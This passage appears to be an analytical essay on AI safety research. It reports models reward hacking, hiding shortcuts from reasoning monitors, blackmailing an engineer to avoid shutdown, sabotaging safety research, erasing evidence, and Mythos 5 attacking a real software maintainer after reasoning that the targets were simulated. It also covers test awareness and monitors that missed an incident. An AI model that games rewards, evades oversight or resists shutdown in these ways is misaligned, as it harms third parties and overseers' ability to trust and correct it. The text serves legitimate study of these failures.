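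The team trained several models further on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that invited cheating, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone, where exaggerating its features counted as a hack. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 percent after training on the documents about a cheating Claude, and fell to 3.5 percent after training on the documents about an honest one. In Haiku, a separate model, the rate rose from 4.1 to 7.2 percent after the first set and fell to 2.9 percent after the second. Two of the smaller models changed in only one direction.

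Learning what reward hacking is therefore did not by itself make the models cheat more, since both sets of documents explained it. Whether the models cheated more or less depended on what the documents claimed, but those claims were partly about how to earn reward. One set described Anthropic's training environments as easy to exploit and hacking as the most efficient way to earn reward. The other described the environments as secure and doing what the user wants as the most efficient way. So the first set may have worked as Hume would have expected, by showing a model that already sought reward where to find it.

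The models' written reasoning gives some support to this. In the largest model, reasoning about how to get reward rose from 0.5 percent of responses to 7.3 percent after training on the documents about a cheating Claude, and to 2.2 percent after training on those about an honest one. Hu and colleagues think the second rise happened because some of the documents recommended honesty as the best way to maximise reward. An agent that keeps a rule because doing so maximises reward is Holmes's bad man, and it would have a motive to cheat if it later found an environment where cheating earned more reward.

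Hu and colleagues then put the Haiku models through more realistic versions of the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. This removed the worst effects, such as attempts to overwrite the code that graded the model's programs, but smaller effects sometimes remained. In another experiment, later training hid the difference between the models until the researchers rewarded them for hacking. All of them then hacked more, but those that had read about a cheating Claude reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

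The near doubling in the largest model would be tolerable on the file server if *m* started at one in 1,000, but not at one in 500. The comparison is rough. The tasks were designed to tempt the models, and some of the hacks were as mild as using pretentious language. Hu and colleagues called the work preliminary, and they trained their models on far more text about the subject, all at once, than is normal.

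### Stories about AI in the first stage of training

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked a similar question about pretraining by comparing four 6.9-billion-parameter models. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, along with fictional machines such as HAL 9000. For the third and fourth, they added millions of invented documents to ordinary text, making up about 1 percent of the total. These documents described AIs in high-stakes situations behaving badly for the third model and well for the fourth.

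The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with one acceptable action and one tempting bad one. In one scenario, an AI has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The invented documents covered situations like those in about two thirds of the scenarios. The team kept situations like the rest out of the documents to see whether any effect would extend to them.

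| What the model read | Bad choices, covered scenarios | Bad choices, held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, with most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| The same, with documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| The same, with documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The first two rows are the best evidence in the experiment that training on text about AI makes a model behave worse. But the blocklist also removed neutral and favourable discussion, so the improvement may not come only from removing stories about bad AIs. The third row is weak evidence, because the added documents raised the rate of bad choices by six percentage points in the scenarios they covered and not at all in the others. Choosing at random would produce a rate of 50 percent, so even this model showed no real preference for misconduct.

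The last row is the most surprising for supporters of limitation. The documents about well-behaved AIs often described an AI that considered a harmful action and decided against it. A model trained on many such accounts made far fewer bad choices than the filtered model, whose training data contained almost nothing about AIs in such situations. Frankfurt thought something was wrong with a person who has to weigh an unthinkable act before rejecting it, yet these small models made better choices when their training included examples of weighing and refusing.

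The benefit remained after all four models went through the same later training. When Tice and colleagues then told the models in the prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one that had read about good AIs chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the one that had read ordinary text. The model that had read about bad AIs also chose badly less often than the ordinary one. But when the team added the documents about bad AIs only towards the end of pretraining, some of the harm survived the later training.

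Choosing between two written options is very different from running commands on a server. The test shows what the model predicts an AI assistant would choose. These models were too weak for the team to test them on long tasks with real tools. Reading about good AIs also did not protect a model against the broad misconduct that can follow narrow training on harmful examples.

### Toxic text as training for restraint

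Why might a model that has read about bad behaviour be easier to correct? Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, give an explanation based on how models store concepts. A network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features overlap. Li and colleagues measured the overlap for a feature *i* as

entanglement of *i* = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other features *j*

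Each *v* is a direction of length 1, so the result lies between 0 and 1. If toxicity and bluntness had an entanglement of 0.8, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity would also push it 0.8 units away from bluntness, and it would lose some of its ability to be plain. In a tiny network with 12 features and four dimensions, the researchers found that a rare feature became less entangled as they added more examples of it.

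They then trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text mixed with varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. An automatic scorer rated the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100. The table compares a model trained without 4chan text with one whose training mixture was 10 percent 4chan text.

| Correction after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
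|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

Steering here pushes the model away from a toxic direction, as with persona vectors. Without correction, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. With any of the corrections in the table, it was less toxic. Strong steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the 4chan model. But with only weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic than the strongly steered clean model and predicted text better.

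The benefit was greatest at about 10 percent. With more 4chan text, the steered models became more toxic again, though still less toxic than the clean one. Li and colleagues recommend that developers find the best proportion by experiment, since it may differ for larger models.

The 4chan text thus increased the model's tendency to write abuse and also gave the designers a better way to reduce it, two effects that are separate in the motivational reply. The net result is good only while the steering stays in place. Anyone who downloads the model can leave the steering out and get the more toxic version. They could also reverse it, and a cleaner direction for toxicity would probably make that easier.

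The finding may not apply to every kind of breach. A model has to read what abusive people write to learn to recognise abuse, so it gets the knowledge and the bad example together. But an agent on the file server can learn what a breach is from a list of protected records, without seeing any agent commit one.

### Cheating with and without permission

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, came closest to changing what a breach means to a model without changing the facts about it. They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in the prompt or through invented documents like those of Hu and colleagues. One trick is to make a program exit with a success signal before the tests have checked anything. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training,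 where such tricks earned full reward.

As expected, the model learned to cheat, but it also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to passing tests. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code for safety research, including the code for the paper itself. Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

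In other runs, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable there. They called this "inoculation prompting". The model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misconduct did not appear.

Both versions knew the same tricks, practised them and were rewarded for them. If knowledge of a breach, or even skill in committing it, were all that mattered, the two should have turned out alike. The difference was in what the reward encouraged. Without permission, the model understood that it was defeating the purpose of the task, and training rewarded it for doing so anyway. It could therefore learn that it is the kind of agent that breaks rules when doing so is rewarded. With permission, the same trick broke no rule, so the reward didn't teach the model whether to respect rules, just as a career of breaking into banks at their request doesn't make a security tester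 a burglar.

This account fits Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' finding that their model became more misaligned when it learned to give false answers it had strongly disbelieved. In both experiments, the damage seems to come from practising what the model takes to be wrong, which requires it to know where the boundary is. So knowing the boundary does affect motive, but the effect depends on what training rewards the agent for doing with that knowledge. An agent that knows the boundary and is rewarded for staying inside it may be practising restraint in the same way.

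This suggests a precaution for a company whose training exercises might accidentally reward an agent for deleting protected records to free space on a file server. The company should repair the exercises, but if it can't find every fault, it could tell the agent that the records are dummies and that any way of freeing space is allowed, so that deleting them would not be practice in disobeying.

The precaution has its own risks. The agent might carry the permission into real work, or decide that a real server is another exercise. The instruction might also make the misconduct depend on a cue rather than prevent it, as harmless examples did in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment. A careful tester would therefore examine the agent with and without the permissive instruction.

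### Penalising the words instead of the act

The obvious way to teach an agent that a shortcut is wrong is to penalise the shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, the notes it makes before it answers. During that training, openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

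Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives further details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any model that Google released. The 61 percent refers to how often words associated with hacking appeared. Someone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have thought it was improving, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common. If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were about 126 at the end, 46 of them silent.

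A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a shortcut always earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt succeeds 40 percent of the time, and mentioning a shortcut reduces the reward by 0.8.

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0.2 |
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.4 |
| Takes the shortcut silently | 1.0 |

The penalty makes honesty better than an open shortcut, but training pushes the model towards whatever earns the most reward, which is the silent shortcut. To make honesty the best choice, the graders would have to catch more than three quarters of silent shortcuts and apply the same penalty to them. They would have to examine the solutions to catch them, because the reasoning no longer reveals the shortcuts.

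The model could have left the shortcut out of its reasoning without intending to hide it, because reasoning that omitted it received more reward. In a comparable run where the graders could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the omissions. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in hacking, because the model might have learned to hack more anyway if hacking was rewarded.

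Such a penalty can therefore teach an agent what gets detected instead of what the rule forbids. That knowledge raises *s* but prevents almost no accidents. A company that never tells its agent how the monitoring works can still reveal it gradually through penalties in training. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Text might also help a model work out when someone is watching. Tice and colleagues favour adding examples of good conduct over removing discussion of bad conduct, but they make an exception for detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

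### Watching for a forbidden thought

In people, trying to avoid a thought may itself keep the thought in mind. The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed that suppression combines a deliberate search for something else to think about, which takes effort, with an automatic check for the unwanted thought, which takes almost none. When a person is tired or busy, the search falters while the check continues, so the unwanted thought comes up more often. An agent with a breach predictor does something similar when it checks each action for signs of a breach.

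*Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) combined 31 studies that compared people trying to suppress a thought with people trying to concentrate on it. Without distraction, the suppressors had the thought in mind less, by 1.38 standard deviations. When people also had another mental task, such as remembering a string of digits, the suppressors had it in mind more, by 0.34 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 63 percent of the distracted suppressors scored above the average person who was concentrating on the thought.

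Wegner also predicted a rebound after people stop suppressing a thought. The meta-analysis found a small rebound (0.19), but it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025) concludes that healthy people can often suppress thoughts and that nobody has convincingly shown the paradoxical effects.

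Part of her evidence comes from a different kind of experiment, in which people learn pairs of words, then see the first word of some pairs and try not to think of the second. Later they remember those second words less well than second words from pairs they learned but didn't see again. In these studies, seeing a reminder and trying not to think of the word weakened the memory instead of keeping it active.

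## Whether agents that know the line keep to it

The motivational reply depends on there being agents that know where the boundary is and still stay within it. In 2025 and 2026, several AI models could correctly identify an action as forbidden or harmful but took it anyway.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models that cheated to get high scores on tasks. When asked afterwards, the models said that this was not what the user wanted. As with the PocketOS agent, such an answer doesn't prove that a model had the rule in mind when it acted. Behavior after an explicit instruction is better evidence. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, compares cheating rates for different versions of a prompt. The rate was 80 percent with the original wording and 95 percent when the prompt asked the model to use only methods that the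 task's designer probably intended. The increase may be due to chance, but the request clearly didn't prevent cheating.

Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* recounts two similar cases from METR's 2026 risk report. An Anthropic agent cheated on a task after a programmer had told it not to. An internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software, then inserted code to erase evidence of how it reached its answer. An agent has little reason to erase evidence unless it expects someone to object, so the erasure is a stronger sign that the breach was deliberate than a later admission would be.

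### An attack the model could recognise as harmful

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, and used fake accounts to push for the code to be accepted. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

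During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it mistook them for simulations, the breach was accidental, and better information should have prevented it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing the information the model had.

An agent on a long task periodically summarizes its record and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet was real. With each version, they let the model continue the task in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be within the exercise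 and whether it would harm a real person.

After about four of the added statements, the model answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers then added a section to the summary reading "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model continued in three of 25 runs.

Learning that a real person would suffer had no visible effect on the model's conduct, as Hume would expect of an agent that doesn't care about such facts. The prohibition stopped it in 22 of 25 runs, so it was not indifferent to rules. But the 12 percent failure rate is far above the roughly one in 300 that the file server could tolerate. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the runs began when the model was already about to attack, and it may have given a line in its own summary less weight than an order from a user.

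Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued it. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models, Mythos 5 and two others from Anthropic.

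### Reasoning towards permission

A model that recognised the harm when asked could still carry on with an attack, partly because it often didn't consider the harm during the run. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, it often reasoned badly. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument they judged plainly invalid. In 90 percent of its answers, the model treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 34 percent, it made the circular argument that the exercise had to be solvable, so its designers must have intended this attack. In 12 percent, it took the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic had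 released the model in June 2026.

Every invalid argument Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed Mythos 5 to continue. Mythos 5 also made more of these errors than less capable models from the same company, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect the motive was to complete the task.

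If they are right, the two sides of the dual-use debate have separated knowledge and motive too sharply. The formula for risk assumes that an agent's motive affects how it uses its breach predictor but not the predictor itself. In this case the motive seems to have distorted the predictor. An agent that badly needs disk space might find the payroll archive and conclude that it must be a test copy, since a real company would have protected it better. The agent would then delete the archive, believing that it was keeping the rule. Adding to the list of protected records would not help much, because the agent would reason about the new entries in the same way.

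This partly resembles Socrates' view that people do wrong because they misjudge what they are choosing. But he expected knowledge to correct the mistake, whereas Mythos 5 still attacked when it had enough information to give the right answer.

### Three models that missed the boundary differently

Anthropic's *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026) examines other cases in which its models broke into real systems during security exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them. The company reran parts of the exercises with altered evidence and found that three of the models had failed for different reasons.

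Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. The company happened to share a name with the exercise's fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. It failed largely because it didn't know the attack was unauthorised, and a better breach predictor would have helped.

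An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a complete replica. When it discovered its mistake, it stopped its attack. In reruns from the same point, the model usually continued the attack, which casts doubt on the explanation that it had a good motive and poor information.

In one of these incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of programs. It kept writing that it was in a simulation, and when it saw signs that it wasn't, it sometimes noted that its next step would work either way. When researchers made the evidence clearer, the model acknowledged more possible harm but acted much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed the results of its commands, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5 that had no task to finish. These copies were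 much more likely to read the results as signs of a real system, so the model could judge the evidence better when it wasn't trying to complete the task.

In July Anthropic said that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. A LessWrong post, *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, questioned this and called for better thinking about what a model believes when its reasoning is motivated. By September the company had said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

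The cause of the biased reasoning remains unclear. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, but they had little information about how the companies train their models. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training runs, but they did not become more frequent as training went on, which suggests that training did not directly reward it.

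None of the models Anthropic studied tried to hide its actions or pursued any goal beyond its exercise. The company thinks such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. A scan of about 481 million records of model activity found no further incidents as serious as the four already known. This is reassuring about the extent of the damage, but it is not an estimate of *m*, the chance that an agent aims at a breach, because few of the models in those records had both a reason to attack a real system and a way to reach one.

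### Why a model stops

To find out how common such attacks were, Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated exercises. In each, the model had a permitted target and a record of failed attempts to reach it, and the researchers tested whether the model would attack someone else instead. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason the models gave in their reasoning for not going through with it.

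| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Forbidden or harmful |
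| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected practical difficulties, so its clean record may reflect a low *s*, the chance that a deliberate attempt succeeds. A more capable model with the same attitude might have attacked. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged the attack forbidden or harmful, as the motivational reply requires. These reasons are only a rough guide, since many runs involved several of them and a model's written reasoning may not show what determined its choice.

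A perfect score proves little at this scale, even if the agent kept to the line for the right reason. Opus 5.5 had no failures in 300 runs. By the rule of three, this shows with 95 percent confidence only that its failure rate in such exercises is below about 1 percent. The researchers also ran each exercise three times, so the runs were not fully independent.

Models do keep to the line in other tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues examined whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in safety research, but open refusal is much less dangerous than hidden sabotage.

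### Training a model on the text of the rules

Developers have tried to get models to act on rules they have learned by training them to reason about those rules. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's method, which starts with a model trained only to be helpful. Researchers add the relevant safety rules to its prompts and collect answers in which its reasoning refers to them. They then delete the rules from the prompts and train the model on the remaining prompts, reasoning and answers, so that it learns to use the rules without being shown them. Finally, they apply reinforcement learning, in which a second model that is given the rules scores the answers.

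The middle stage teaches the model the rules and trains it to consult them. The last stage rewards it for acting on them. OpenAI's o1, trained this way, followed the company's safety policies more closely than the earlier GPT-4o did and was harder to trick.

One critic praised the results but thought the method suited a model that already aimed to comply but made mistakes about how. On this view, studying the rules more carefully would only make a model with other aims better at pursuing them. This is the dual-use argument applied to a training method. OpenAI has a partial answer, because the last stage of training is meant to change the model's tendencies as well as its knowledge. But that stage can reward only compliance that the scoring model can detect.

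In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, used deliberative alignment against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues taught two OpenAI models a short set of principles against acting covertly, then gave them 26 kinds of test that differed from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini.

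A rate of 0.4 percent is one in 250, close to what the file server can tolerate. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be undergoing a test of their alignment, that is, whether they reliably act as intended. They acted covertly less often when the researchers strengthened this suspicion and more often when the researchers weakened it. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models noticing the tests.

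An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and never acts covertly in those. If its overall rate of covert action is 0.4 percent, it acts covertly in 4 percent of the tests it doesn't recognise. If it treats real work like those tests, its rate there will also be 4 percent, ten times the overall rate.

### Teaching the reasons as well

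*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of correcting a known fault in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In fictional dilemmas, the models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a competing AI's research or framed someone for a crime. They could describe what was wrong with their actions. In one example, a model noted in its reasoning that its plan "could be considered blackmail", but chose it because it judged its assigned goal more important.

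The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI refused the bad option, but this worked poorly. They then used the same kind of dilemma but prompted the model to explain its refusals in terms of ethics and values, and removed that prompt before training. They also tried examples in which a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice.

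| Training examples | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| The AI refuses | 15% |
| The AI refuses and explains its values | About 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | About 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | About 1% |

The advice examples needed only about one twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set of refusals, but their quality mattered a great deal. Before training, Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Without that rewriting, the rate was 19 percent.

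A refusal on its own shows a model where the boundary is in one case. The explanation shows which considerations should decide it, and the model can apply them in cases the examples don't cover. After training on the advice, a model in the blackmail scenario listed blackmail among its options, explained what was wrong with it and accepted the shutdown. Like Tice and colleagues' models, it behaved better after practising how to consider and reject a bad option.

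One variation resembles inoculation prompting in reverse. The researchers trained the model on good answers placed after an instruction to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. This reduced later misconduct more than training on the same kind of answers without the instruction. This may be because the model was practising how to keep to its values against an order, whereas in inoculation prompting the permission to cheat had removed that conflict.

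The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behaved well, before any practice in conversation. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, though the stories weren't about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. In smaller models, the benefit lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour.

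Knowing the constitution was not quite the same as accepting it. The models gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?", and the gap remained even in the released model, Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues read the gap as a sign that the model has not fully taken on the character they call Claude. Hart distinguished people who can report a rule from people who treat it as their own standard, and the two questions may measure a similar difference.

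Training on dilemmas close to the test lowered misconduct on that test but did not reduce it on a broader set of checks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, hardly ever blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training. A company that relied on the blackmail test would no longer have seen evidence of misconduct, even though most of the problem remained.

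When Anthropic published these results in May 2026, it had used the better methods on every production model since Opus 4.5. Mythos 5 came out the following month, probably with the same kind of training, and attacked the software project within weeks. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their tests covered particular scenarios and that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewarded cheating. Teaching reasons made models behave better across a wider range of cases, but the improvement did not extend to a long security exercise with no permitted solution.

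### Tests that a model can recognise

Anyone relying on a model's motives has to be able to tell whether it keeps to the boundary all the time or only when it is observed. Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5 in the simulated exercises, but they also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in 2 percent of its runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45 percent of the time, much less often than the newer models did. Järviniemi and colleagues could not say how much of the improvement came from better motives and how much came from being better at detecting tests.

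A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation causes the opposite problem. GPT-6 Astra wrote, correctly, in 89 percent of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, but it might have behaved better towards people it believed were real. Anthropic had the same problem when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30 percent of runs, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. In a simulation, a model that would never harm a real person may write the same thing as a model that is rationalizing an attack.

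Reading a model's reasoning doesn't always reveal whether it is keeping to the rules either. Anthropic tested a monitor that examines the reasoning after a run has finished. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Google's accidental penalty had made shortcuts disappear from a model's reasoning, whereas Mythos 5's reasoning openly included the harmful plan and an innocent explanation for it. Anthropic's live monitors caught such behaviour reliably. They block dangerous actions as they happen and don't need to establish the agent's motives.

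In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. The results from Claude Sonnet 4.5 show that this can happen even when developers don't intend to mislead anyone, since its developers were trying to remove the fault the test had revealed.

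### Low risk from weak models

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work at METR, give the most direct outside judgement of a company's case that its models are safe in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers both motive and ability. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the more likely kinds of misalignment.

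METR's reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models' misalignment was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review's publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

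In terms of the formula, they were confident that *s* was low for catastrophic breaches and much less confident about *m*, which is enough to conclude that the risk is low for now. But the motivational reply is supposed to explain why an agent would be safe even when it has the knowledge and ability to do harm, so a finding that depends on a lack of ability gives it little support.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company will accept one successful deliberate breach in a million tasks. If a model that tried would succeed only once in 1,000 attempts, the company can tolerate a bad motive in one task in 1,000. About 3,000 clean test runs would show with 95 percent confidence that the rate of bad motives is below that. If a later model would succeed half the time, the company can tolerate a bad motive in only one task in 500,000, and would need about 1.5 million clean runs, all in situations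 the model could not tell from real work.

It is uncertain how long limited ability will keep providing this protection. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered models that speed up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
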